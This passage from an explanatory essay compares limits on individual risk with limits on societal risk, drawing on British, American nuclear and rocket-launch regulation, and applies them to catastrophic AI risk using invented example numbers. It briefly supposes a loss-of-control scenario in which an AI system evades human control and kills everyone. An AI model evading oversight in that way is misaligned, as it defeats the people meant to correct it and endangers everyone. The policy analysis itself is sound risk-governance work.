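# Setting acceptable levels of catastrophic AI risk: limits for individuals and limits for whole populations

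## What individual risk and societal risk mean

Regulators of nuclear power stations, chemical works and aircraft limit the danger to human life that an operator may create. Some limits protect each person by capping the yearly chance that someone living near a plant will die from it. Others protect the population as a whole by capping how often an accident may kill a large number of people at once. Governments and AI companies now face a similar task for catastrophic harm from advanced AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 companies committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to set thresholds above which they would treat severe risks from their models as intolerable. The commitment did not specify what such a threshold should measure, and the older industries are the obvious place to look for an answer.

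Much of the vocabulary comes from Britain. After leading the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of "individual and social risk". HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). It addressed the document to the general public because it believed that the people who bear a risk should have a say in whether it is tolerable.

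In this literature, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. HSE splits it into three components that an estimate has to include explicitly: an event, the probability of that event over some period, and the severity of what follows. For example, an estimate could be that a tank failure that kills 100 people has a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year.

### Three measures of one plant

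Take an invented chlorine works with 4,000 neighbours, where three accidents are possible.

| Accident | Frequency per year | Deaths | Frequency × deaths | Frequency of accidents with at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve leak | 0.01 (1 in 100) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0111 |
| Pipe rupture | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | 20 | 0.02 | 0.0011 |
| Tank failure | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

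Expected deaths are the average number of deaths a year, calculated by multiplying each possible death toll by its yearly probability and adding the results. For the works, the sum is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04 deaths a year, or one death every 25 years on average.

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills a particular or typical person. If a hazard is expected to cause 0.04 deaths a year among 4,000 people living nearby, their average individual risk is 1 in 100,000 a year.

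Societal risk, or population-level risk, is the risk that one event kills many people. It is expressed as a frequency for each death toll. At the works, an accident that kills 100 people has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year.

An individual risk figure means little unless it specifies who bears the risk. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average risk of 1 in 20 million would be meaningless because very few people hang-glide. An average would also be misleading for the works, since a family beside the fence faces a higher risk than a family at the far end of town. To address this, *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a separate regulator since 2014, usually bases the calculation on a hypothetical member of the public who lives on the site boundary or whose habits bring the highest exposure.

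Societal risk can be high even where the risk to each individual is low. HSE describes a supermarket built where someone living in a house would have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of receiving a "dangerous dose" of gas, heat or blast, which would kill only the more susceptible. A shopper who spends an hour a week there is present for 1/168 of the time, so their risk is about 1 in 17 million a year. But the shop is full of people all day, so an accident would be a disaster. HSE's planning advice therefore treated a shop with 100 people in it at peak times as equivalent to ten houses.

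Expected deaths can hide the same difference. Suppose a second plant, also with 4,000 neighbours, has only one possible accident, which would kill all of them and has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. Its expected deaths are 0.04 a year and its average individual risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, the same as at the first plant. Only the frequencies of the different death tolls distinguish the two plants. For this reason, HSE preferred to keep the full table of outcomes and probabilities and use a single total only as a supplement.

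HSE's notion of societal risk covered more than deaths. It also included evacuation, land that nobody can use afterwards, lost electricity and political shock, all of which followed the Chernobyl accident. In principle, one could price these harms and add them up, but HSE judged that there was no agreed method. It instead used a simpler measure, the yearly chance of an accident that kills about a given number of people.

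### How to read an F-N curve

An F-N curve plots statements of that kind on one graph. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N *or more* people. Both axes usually run in powers of ten because the values span a wide range.

The last column of the table gives the curve for the chlorine works. Each value adds the frequency of one accident to the frequencies of all the deadlier ones. Only the tank failure kills 100 or more, so F at N = 100 is 0.0001. The pipe rupture and the tank failure both kill at least 20, so F at N = 20 is 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. All three accidents kill at least one person, so F at N = 1 is 0.0111, or roughly one fatal accident in 90 years. Lowering N can only add accidents to the total, so the curve never rises from left to right.

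F is the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, though it is most often misread as the frequency of accidents that kill exactly N. At N = 50, F for the works is 0.0001 even though no possible accident there kills exactly 50 people, because the tank failure kills more than 50. Historical records also give values of F. HSE put the worldwide frequency of chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths at about 0.25 a year, or one every four years.

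A limit on societal risk is a point or a line on the same graph, and the plant's curve has to stay below it. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets a single point as the limit for major industrial sites. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The chlorine works, at 1 in 10,000 for N = 50, is within the limit. The second works, at 1 in 100,000, is within it by a wider margin, although its one possible accident would kill everyone in the neighbourhood. A single point limits only the total frequency of accidents of a given size or larger, so it doesn't distinguish between 50 deaths and 4,000.

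### Acceptance criteria and the three British bands

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule stating under what conditions someone may take a risk. Some criteria are numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues also mention non-numerical ones, such as that the operator uses the best available technology or that the people affected have consented. Numerical limits differ in their units. American aviation guidance, for example, limits the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

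The British scheme sets two numerical limits and a rule for risks between them. For a member of the public near a nuclear plant, an individual risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and no ordinary benefit can justify it. A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 a year is broadly acceptable, and inspectors will not usually press for further reductions. A risk between the two limits is tolerable, but the operator may go ahead only after making it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. ONR still applies both limits to accidents at nuclear sites.

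HSE based the upper figure on the highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, about 1 in 1,000 a year. It reasoned that members of the public should bear at most a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000, which matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower figure is close to the risk of electrocution at home, which does not lead people to change how they live. HSE deliberately called the middle band tolerable rather than acceptable. People who tolerate a risk put up with it for some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further when possible.

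ALARP has a definite legal meaning. ONR quotes a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment that requires weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The operator may stop reducing the risk only when the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to it. The chlorine works, at 1 in 100,000, falls in the tolerable band, so this test applies to its owner. Suppose a second shut-off valve would halve the frequency of pipe ruptures. That saves 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01 expected deaths a year, or 0.2 over a working life of 20 years. At the £1 million that HSE used in 2001 as the value of preventing one death, the benefit is £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the owner refuse any valve that costs more. ONR has no formula for gross disproportion, but it starts from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks. With that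 factor, the owner could refuse only a valve costing more than £2 million. For a lower risk, the factor would be smaller.

The two numbers matter less than a newcomer might expect. According to ONR, the legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, in all three bands. No legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable, and the bands are a policy for directing inspectors' attention. HSE remarked that the upper limits "rarely bite", since most industries do much better. Anyone who applies the figure of 1 in 10,000 to another technology without ALARP has adopted a backstop but left out the part of the scheme that drives risk down.

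### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

For AI, three sorts of threshold are in use or under discussion, and they differ in what they measure.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, like the limits for chemical works. It might forbid a developer from releasing a model that raises the yearly probability of an attack with 1,000 deaths by more than a given amount. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations,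 above which it classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" and places further duties on the provider.

Developers mostly use capability thresholds because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to test for than risk. Compute is easy to count and to forecast early, but it is a poor guide to danger because better algorithms can give a small model a harmful ability, while a large model may be harmless. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Risk is what matters, but estimating it takes far more than testing the model. It also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how competent and determined they are, and how well society could defend itself. Aviation regulators can draw on crash data and well-understood types of failure, but the Frontier Model Forum points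 out that AI has little such history and may fail in unprecedented ways.

Capability is only a proxy for risk. If two developers have equally capable models, but one serves a few vetted customers and the other lets anyone download and modify its model, the risks differ. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds seemed mostly to ask whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. The researchers recommend that a developer or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the pathways from a model's abilities to harm and use them to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. A limit on societal risk would then shape decisions even if nobody could reliably measure a model against it directly, though the threshold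 would be only as good as the map of pathways used to set it.

### The AI events in question

These thresholds address a few types of catastrophe. Someone might use a model to help acquire a biological weapon and start a pandemic. Criminals or a hostile state might use one to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Or an AI system might evade human control and cause large-scale harm by itself, which researchers call loss of control.

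These all differ from an accident at the chlorine works at each stage of the standard calculation. To find an individual risk, HSE starts with failure rates for pumps, valves and operators, taken from records. It then works out how much gas or radioactivity each failure would release, where the wind would carry it, and what dose would reach a person at a given spot, indoors or out. Finally, it adds up the chances of harm from all the significant failures. For AI, there are few past accidents from which to take failure rates. An AI model also has no site, so an analyst can't place the most exposed person at its fence or assume that exposure falls with distance. A pandemic can reach people on every continent, whether or not they have ever used the model.

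HSE warned that its criteria for accidents with many deaths apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for other hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying them to AI is a larger extrapolation, because a dam or stadium has a known location and a countable number of people at risk, and an AI catastrophe may have neither.

Deliberate attacks are also hard to cover with numerical limits. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, uses its numerical framework only for safety, not security, because an "intelligent adversary" plans, and the probability of a plan cannot readily be estimated the way many safety risks can. For security, it judges the threat, the attractiveness of the target and the possible consequences qualitatively. Biological attacks and attacks on power grids both involve such an adversary, and an AI system that evades human control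 might act like one. Any numerical limit on catastrophic AI risk would therefore have to cover kinds of hazard that ONR, despite its experience with such limits, excludes from its own.

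## Testing whether a limit on individual risk is enough

The two invented chemical works have the same average individual risk, although the worst accident would kill 100 people at one and 4,000 at the other. This can happen with any hazard because of the way individual risks add up.

### Expected deaths are the sum of individual risks

Suppose a hazard threatens n people. Let p₁ be the yearly probability that it kills the first person, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on. To count a year's deaths, write 1 for each person the hazard kills and 0 for everyone else, then add up the entries. The first person's entry is 1 with probability p₁ and 0 otherwise, so on average it is p₁. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which gives:

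expected deaths = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This holds whether or not the deaths are connected. If one person's death makes a neighbour's more likely, very high and very low totals become more common, but the average total stays the same. Rocket engineers use the same identity. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions*, a textbook treatment of launch safety, defines the collective risk of a launch as the total risk to everyone exposed, often measured as the mean number of casualties.

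If a regulator caps each person's risk of death at L a year, expected deaths in a population of n people can't exceed n × L a year. But the cap doesn't limit how many people could die in a single event.

If a technology exposes each of 8 billion people to a 1 in a million risk of death each year, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year. If the deaths are independent of one another, the annual toll will almost always fall between 7,700 and 8,300, because its standard deviation is about 89.

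Now suppose a second technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, and otherwise kills nobody. Each person's annual risk is still one in a million, and expected deaths are still 8,000 a year. Over a century, however, the first technology kills about 800,000 people, while the second most likely kills no one but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone.

Most real hazards fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe the link between two people's deaths by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the deaths are independent and 1 if both people always live or die together. If everyone has the same risk p and every pair has the same correlation, then:

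variance of yearly deaths = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

A limit on p does not restrict ρ, which can greatly increase the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). With ρ = 1, the standard deviation is about 8 million deaths, against an average of 8,000. Because n is so large, even a correlation of one in a million raises the standard deviation from 89, its value when ρ = 0, to about 8,000, as large as the average.

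An F-N curve shows the difference. The independent deaths are 8,000 events a year with one death each, so F is 8,000 at N = 1 and zero for any higher N. The all-or-nothing technology gives a flat line at one in a million from N = 1 to N = 8 billion. On ordinary axes, rather than axes marked in powers of ten, the area under each curve is 8,000. The area under such a curve equals the expected number of casualties, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for rocket operators, *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024). An individual limit caps this area but does not restrict the curve's shape.

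### The four-scenario example

In this example, a company is about to release an AI model whose release could cause four catastrophes. All the numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for a real model. Nobody can tell beforehand whom the first three catastrophes would kill, so the last column treats everyone alive as equally likely to be a victim.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Average individual risk per year |
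|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a city's power grid | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |
| Attack on a national power grid | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 800 million |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 | 1 in 80 million |
| Loss of control that kills everyone | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 800 | 1 in 10 million |
| All four | | | 911 | about 1 in 8.8 million |

The release's risk to an individual is almost nine times lower than the stricter British limit of 1 in a million a year. Yet each year the release has about a 1 in 900 chance of killing at least 10,000 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing at least a million.

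Most of the individual risk comes from the extinction scenario, which accounts for 800 of the 911 expected deaths. If the company ruled out the pandemic completely, individual risk would fall by only 11%. But if its analysts had put extinction at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10 million, the release would narrowly fail. The result therefore depends mostly on the probability of extinction, which is the hardest to estimate because extinction has no precedent. The pandemic and the grid attacks have closer precedents but barely affect the result.

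### Where the two kinds of limit part and where they meet

An event with yearly frequency f that kills k of the n people alive adds f × k/n to the average individual risk. Under an individual limit of L, the event's frequency can therefore be at most L × n/k. The table applies this formula to a limit of 1 in a million a year, assuming each event is the only hazard.

| Deaths in one event | Share of humanity | Highest frequency allowed |
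|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 80 million | 80 a year |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 4 every 5 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 1 every 125 years |
| 100 million | 1 in 80 | 1 every 12,500 years |
| 4 billion | 1 in 2 | 1 every 500,000 years |
| 8 billion | everyone | 1 every million years |

The smaller the share of humanity that an event kills, the less an individual limit restricts it. For example, a technology that killed a million people every 125 years would satisfy an individual limit that sounds very strict.

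Everyone dies in an extinction event, so each person's risk of dying in one equals the probability that it happens, and the two kinds of limit are the same. For an event that kills half of humanity, individual risk is still half the probability of the event. Extinction might call for an even lower limit because it would also end all future generations, but that is a separate argument about how much weight to give extinction.

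A regulator could respond by tightening the individual limit. In 1981, Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, proposed a much lower figure for reactors. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives Starr's design target as 1 in 100 million per person a year. Applied to the whole world, that target would cap expected deaths at 80 a year, and the four-scenario release would exceed the cap by a factor of 11. The tighter limit would still allow an event that kills 10,000 people once every 125 years.

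A limit on individual risk applies the same number to disasters of every size. To keep events that kill a million people rarer than one in a million years, a regulator would have to limit each person's risk of death to 1 in 8 billion a year. At a chlorine works with 4,000 neighbours, the same limit would allow one death every two million years, which no works could plausibly achieve. The regulator therefore has to limit the frequency of disasters directly, with a suitable limit for each death toll.

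### The American nuclear goals

The NRC intended to protect both individuals and society. It began developing numerical safety goals after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards produced a first draft in 1980. According to the NRC, the draft set separate limits for individuals and for society. The societal limit capped total delayed cancer deaths at 10 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, with a goal of fewer than two. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for the same output. The draft also gave slightly more weight to accidents with many early deaths.

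Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, suggested limiting large accidents directly, using lines on a graph of frequency against deaths. One version capped the frequency of accidents causing 100 eventual cancer deaths at one per 10,000 reactor-years.

The NRC adopted neither approach. It published a proposal in 1982, revised it in 1983 for a two-year trial, and issued the final policy in 1986. The 1983 version states two goals in words. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and societal risks should be comparable to or lower than those of other ways of generating electricity, without adding significantly to other societal risks. Two numerical objectives accompany them:

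- For an average individual within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For the population within 50 miles, the risk of death from cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The 1986 policy kept the first objective and reduced the distance in the second from 50 miles to 10. In *Why De Minimis?*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007) puts the first objective at 1 in 2 million a year.

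Although the second objective refers to a population, it limits average individual risk over a wider area. The number of deaths it allows grows with the population. Suppose cancer kills 2 in every 1,000 people a year, so that 0.1% of the risk is 2 in a million. The objective then allows 0.2 expected cancer deaths a year if 100,000 people live inside the circle, and 10 if 5 million do. The average resident's risk is 2 in a million in both cases. The objective sets no fixed limit on group loss, and it doesn't restrict how many people one accident may kill.

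A guideline in the 1982 proposal was closer to a limit on disasters. It limited the likelihood of a large core melt to less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, regardless of how many people lived nearby. A regulator could similarly cap the probability that an AI model escapes its developer's control, even if nobody could say how many deaths would follow. The nuclear goals are a less useful guide to misuse of AI. The 1983 policy excluded sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring the risk of it.

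### The American launch rules

The rules for rocket launches do more to protect the population as a whole. Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* sets limits for each launch in casualties, which include serious injuries as well as deaths. The probability that any given member of the public becomes a casualty may not exceed 1 in a million. Expected casualties among the whole public may not exceed 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. (People in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites come under separate limits.)

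These two limits are equally strict when a launch exposes 100 people, since 100 risks of 1 in a million add up to 1 in 10,000. If a launch exposes a million people, the collective limit caps their average risk at 1 in 10 billion, which is 10,000 times stricter than the individual limit. Under a collective limit, the average risk per person must therefore be lower when more people are exposed.

But expected casualties are still an average, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a 1 in 10 million chance of 1,000 casualties both come to 0.0001 expected casualties. A third rule covers rare but severe accidents. For each reasonably foreseeable type of failure, the operator assumes that the failure has happened and calculates the expected casualties in areas that nobody controls for the launch. If the result is above 0.001, the operator needs a system for aborting the flight or has to show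 that the vehicle is reliable enough. For a failure that would cause 1,000 casualties, the result is a million times that threshold, however improbable the failure is.

Light aircraft provide a comparison. The FAA examined 12,644 fatal accidents in general aviation between 1982 and 2019 and found that 117 of them killed someone on the ground. Each fatal accident caused an average of about 0.01 deaths on the ground, ten times the figure in the launch rule.

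The four-scenario release would pass an individual limit of 1 in a million but exceed a collective limit of 0.0001 by a factor of about nine million. The comparison is rough because the launch limits are per launch rather than per year and count injuries. A limit's level is also separate from its type. Still, the choice between an individual and a collective limit can determine whether a release is allowed.

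Britain also uses both kinds of limit for major industrial sites, with the 50-death limit alongside the limits on individual risk.

### The case for protecting each person

Individual limits are still useful, because a limit on the total can permit serious unfairness. A cap of one expected death a year would let a company expose one known person to near-certain death, as long as everyone else was safe. It would also let a family living next to a plant bear most of its risk while the whole country benefits from its products. A cap on each person's risk rules out both. It also fits the contractualist view in moral philosophy that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects.

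Starr distinguished between individual and societal systems for valuing harm. The individual system assigns a growing social cost to each further day of a person's disability, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that Starr thought autocratic governments and military organisations relied too heavily on societal thresholds to preserve their regimes, while democracies used both systems. Khlaaf and Myers West see a similar shift towards societal values in American AI policy, which they attribute to its military priorities, and they object that it is happening without democratic deliberation.

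Their warning is a good reason not to replace protection of the individual with a calculation about society, but it is a weaker objection to adding a limit on large disasters. If a developer has to satisfy both limits, the added limit can rule out more releases but can't permit a harm that the individual limit forbids.

Individual limits are also easier to check than population limits at a factory, but this advantage mostly disappears for AI. A factory inspector can estimate the risk at the nearest house without working out the full death toll of every accident. In the four-scenario AI example, calculating the individual risk meant estimating the probability and death toll of each catastrophe, adding up the expected deaths and dividing by 8 billion. A population limit requires the same estimates, and converting them to an individual risk discards information about how the deaths cluster.

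### Adler's objections and the replies

In *Against "Individual Risk"*, Adler (2005) criticises American health and safety agencies for basing so many decisions on individual risk. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency lists a carcinogenic substance as hazardous waste if the risk of death to highly exposed people would exceed 1 in 10,000. The Food and Drug Administration has traditionally treated the risk from certain carcinogens in food as negligible if it is below 1 in a million.

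One of Adler's objections is that these tests ignore the number of people at risk. He compares a waste dump near 10,000 people, a workplace chemical that affects a million workers and a chemical in the drinking water of 100 million people. Each person's risk is 1 in a million in all three cases, but expected deaths are 0.01, 1 and 100. The drinking water is almost certain to kill someone, and the dump is almost certain not to. Adler concludes that regulators should use population risk or another measure that accounts for the number of people exposed.

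Adler uses "population risk" to mean the total number of deaths. This total differs between the dump and the drinking water, but the expected total is about the same for 8,000 separate deaths a year as for a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction. His argument about population size therefore supports a collective limit like the one for rocket launches. The case for limiting the frequency of large disasters also depends on how many deaths happen at once.

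A defender of individual limits could reply that benefits often grow with the population too. If a chemical protects 100 million people from disease, and that protection justifies a risk of 1 in a million to each of them, it isn't obvious why the number of people should matter. This is a good reply when deaths happen separately and the people at risk also receive the benefits. It is much less convincing for an AI catastrophe, which could kill people who never used the model. A million deaths at once could also overwhelm hospitals and destabilise governments, and an individual's risk of death doesn't measure those losses.

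Adler also objects that the agencies' risk figures are frequencies, such as the share of people with a given exposure who die of cancer. He argues that a regulator concerned with welfare should instead use degrees of belief, meaning how likely it considers each outcome given the evidence. An individual risk figure for AI catastrophes would have to be a degree of belief, because there are so few past accidents to count. It would have less of the apparent objectivity that makes such figures attractive for chemicals.

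His 2007 article extends the criticism to low-probability cut-offs in general. Consider an outcome O with probability P. A perfectly rational regulator concerned with welfare would value a policy as:

P × (expected welfare if O happens) + (1 − P) × (expected welfare if O does not happen)

In this formula, nothing changes abruptly when P falls below 1 in a million. Adler doubts two practical arguments for a cut-off. The first is that officials have limited time, so a cut-off might be justified as a shortcut, but he finds no good method for telling which shortcuts are accurate enough. The second is that a definite number might be easier to enforce than a vague standard, but he argues that people can dispute the risk assessment behind the number, which makes compliance hard to monitor.

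These doubts also apply to population limits. The cut-offs Adler criticises include designing flood defences for a flood with a 1% yearly chance, and a limit on disasters with a million deaths would be another such cut-off. His argument is a reason to be cautious about any numerical limit, but it is no reason to prefer limits on individual risk to limits on large disasters.

### When an individual limit is enough

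A limit on individual risk is enough when deaths are independent of one another and the expected total is tolerable. If an AI system for medical advice occasionally misleads a patient because of something unusual about that patient's case, the yearly death toll would stay close to its average. But if every copy of the system had the same fault, one bad update could harm many patients in the same week, and individual risk would no longer be an adequate measure of the danger.

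A limit on individual risk can also be enough when only a few people are exposed. If an experiment could harm only the 30 people in a laboratory, an accident could kill at most 30. If a regulator would tolerate such an accident as often as the individual limit allows, it doesn't need a separate limit for the whole population.

At the other extreme, a regulator concerned only with human extinction could use either kind of limit, because each person's risk equals the probability of extinction.

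The grid attacks and the pandemic in the four-scenario example fit none of these cases. Each could kill many people at once, though most of humanity would survive, and nobody knows where it would happen. To restrict them, a regulator has to limit how often events of that size may happen. It can also keep an individual limit so that the remaining risk doesn't fall too heavily on a few people.

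## Counting exposure when no particular person can be named

The four-scenario example divided its expected deaths equally among everyone alive because nobody could name the likely victims. An analyst may be unable to name the people at risk for several different reasons, and a limit on individual risk works much better in some of these cases than in others.

### Four ways to have no identifiable victim

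Sometimes the people at risk exist and share a feature that endangers them, but nobody has a list of them. Power cuts, for example, are especially dangerous to people who depend on electric ventilators at home. Suppose there are a million such people worldwide and that both grid attacks would kill only them. The two attacks cause 11 expected deaths a year, so each member has a yearly risk of about 1 in 91,000, which is 11 times the level HSE treats as broadly acceptable. Averaged over all of humanity, the same deaths give a yearly risk of 1 in 730 million.

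An individual limit can therefore protect people whom nobody can name, as long as the analyst calculates the risk for the right group. HSE gives the example of gas use in Great Britain, which killed about 1 in 1.5 million people each year in the late 1990s. That is below the broadly acceptable level, but some landlords skipped safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. A societal limit would also restrict how often one event may kill thousands of people in the vulnerable group.

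In other cases, most clearly the extinction scenario, everyone is exposed about equally, so no group is at much higher risk than the rest. A cap on each person's risk then limits only average deaths, while a societal limit restricts the disaster itself. HSE accepts that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that the public won't tolerate, and it gives the response to a railway disaster as an example.

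An unknown attacker creates a different difficulty because exposure has no fixed location. Suppose the attacker in the city scenario is equally likely to choose any of 100 cities, each with a million residents. The attack has a yearly probability of 1 in 100 and kills 100 people, so each resident's risk is 1 in 100 million a year. If one city strengthens its grid, the attacker chooses among the other 99. Risk falls to zero in the protected city and rises by about 1% everywhere else. A regulator who checked an individual limit only in the protected city would see an improvement, while one who checked a limit on the frequency of attacks would see that an attack was still just as likely.

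Safety regulators sometimes plan for deliberate acts. In *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), on which most national radiation rules draw, ICRP asks designers to consider malicious events as well as accidents and to add safeguards in proportion to the probability of these events. Where a probability is too uncertain to estimate, HSE assumes that the event will happen and considers only the consequences. This method can't produce an individual risk, which is a probability, but it can produce a death toll, which is one of the two quantities a societal limit needs.

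Some of the people at risk may not have been born yet. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and misuse it decades later. An individual limit can still apply to the risk faced by whoever is alive in a given year, and a societal limit can apply to the number of deaths that year. Neither limit requires knowing who those people will be, although the moral case for protecting future people is harder to state.

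### The hypothetical person

Regulators rarely calculate the risk to an actual person, and HSE gives three reasons for this. It interprets British case law as allowing it to act before anyone is exposed to a hazard, so there may be no one to assess. Assessing everyone separately would also take too many resources, and it would be hard to draw general lessons from thousands of separate results.

When no particular person can be named, exposure can be counted for an imaginary person in a fixed relation to the hazard. For long-term exposure to a chemical at work, this might be someone in good health who works exactly 40 hours a week. Because the limit is set for this imaginary person, it protects whoever holds the job, and an employer can't make a dangerous job look safe by dismissing workers every few months.

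Assessing one hazard may require several hypothetical people. For a nuclear site, HSE describes a child who never leaves the nearest house, someone who regularly eats the largest plausible amount of the most contaminated local food, and someone who stands at the point of highest dose throughout an accidental release. Inspectors then check whether the real people nearby fit these profiles. If the safeguards are inadequate for some of them, the operator may need stricter ones.

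Radiation protection uses a similar device called the representative person. ICRPaedia's *Representative person* (2019) defines this as someone whose dose is typical of the most highly exposed people in a group, excluding those with extreme habits. A consultation draft, ICRP's *Assessing Dose of the Representative Individual for the Purpose of Radiation Protection* (2005), considers it cautious but acceptable to assume that this person eats staple foods at the 95th percentile, which for many of those foods is about three times the average amount. It warns against choosing an extreme value for every habit at once, since hardly anyone would combine them all. If the analyst works with a range of possible doses, there should be less than about a 5% chance that a randomly chosen member of the population exceeds the limit. The draft also says that the people in such forecasts "may or may not exist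 in the future", so regulators were protecting unborn and unidentifiable people long before the question arose for AI.

Using a representative person to set a limit depends on exposure being uneven. Around a chemical works, risk falls with distance, so a limit that protects the nearest household protects everyone else even more. Expected deaths also stay low because few people live close to the works. If a technology exposed everyone on Earth to the average risk at the invented chlorine works, 1 in 100,000 a year, the representative person would face no more risk than the average neighbour of the works, but expected deaths would rise from 0.04 a year to 80,000.

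An analyst could still invent a highly exposed person for a pandemic, such as a nurse with a weak immune system in a crowded city. If the nurse's risk is ten times the average, the pandemic in the four-scenario example exposes the nurse to a risk of 1 in 8 million a year, well within a limit of 1 in a million. Identifying such people may show whom to vaccinate first, but it doesn't make the limit better at restricting pandemic risk.

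Adding up such small risks differs from the calculation ICRP warns against, which sums trivial radiation doses over many people to estimate cancer deaths. The radiation calculation starts from a tiny dose and assumes a tiny risk from it, so any error in that assumption grows with the population. The AI calculation starts with a pandemic that kills a million people and divides to get the tiny individual risk. The estimate of the pandemic's probability may be badly wrong, but the large death toll doesn't come from adding up trivial harms.

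### How strong is a complaint about a tiny risk?

The arithmetic doesn't settle what a person with a 1 in 8.8 million chance of being killed can object to. Philosophers have argued about this mostly within contractualism, especially T. M. Scanlon's version, in which an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and don't add them up. In one of Scanlon's examples, a television worker is getting painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup broadcast for about 15 minutes. No single viewer has a complaint as strong as his, however many viewers would be upset.

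Ex ante contractualists judge an act by each person's prospects beforehand, so they give a complaint less weight the less likely the harm is. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends this approach. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) retells one of Frick's cases, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second 9.99.

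Anyone choosing for a single child would pick the second vaccine. Frick argues that the same choice is right for all one million children, even though about 1,000 of them will die, because it was in each child's interest when the decision was made. But Frick would not accept a third vaccine that saves 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 whom doctors can name. Each of those 1,000 has a complaint against dying soon, and that complaint is not discounted for probability. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes, but Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his position and credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

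Rüger objects by changing one detail of the third vaccine. Doctors have tested every child and know that the vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000, but a computer fault has erased the names. The same children will still die. Yet as far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9% chance of survival, so Frick's approach permits the vaccine. It is hard to see why losing the names should make those deaths easier to justify. The objection also applies to the ventilator users, since a developer would seem to owe them less if it never looked for the list.

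Ex post contractualists hold that someone will bear the whole harm and that this person's complaint should count in full. Michael Otsuka (2015), in *Risking Life and Limb*, tests the idea with a series of cases that Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, sets out. To stop a pathogen that would kill millions, a government must release a lesser hazard over Florida or California. In Florida, it would cost one known man, Bob Johnson, a leg. In California, the details vary:

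- In Dust, exactly one of 40 million Californians has a gene that makes the hazard fatal, and nobody knows which one.
- In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel picks exactly one Californian at random to die.
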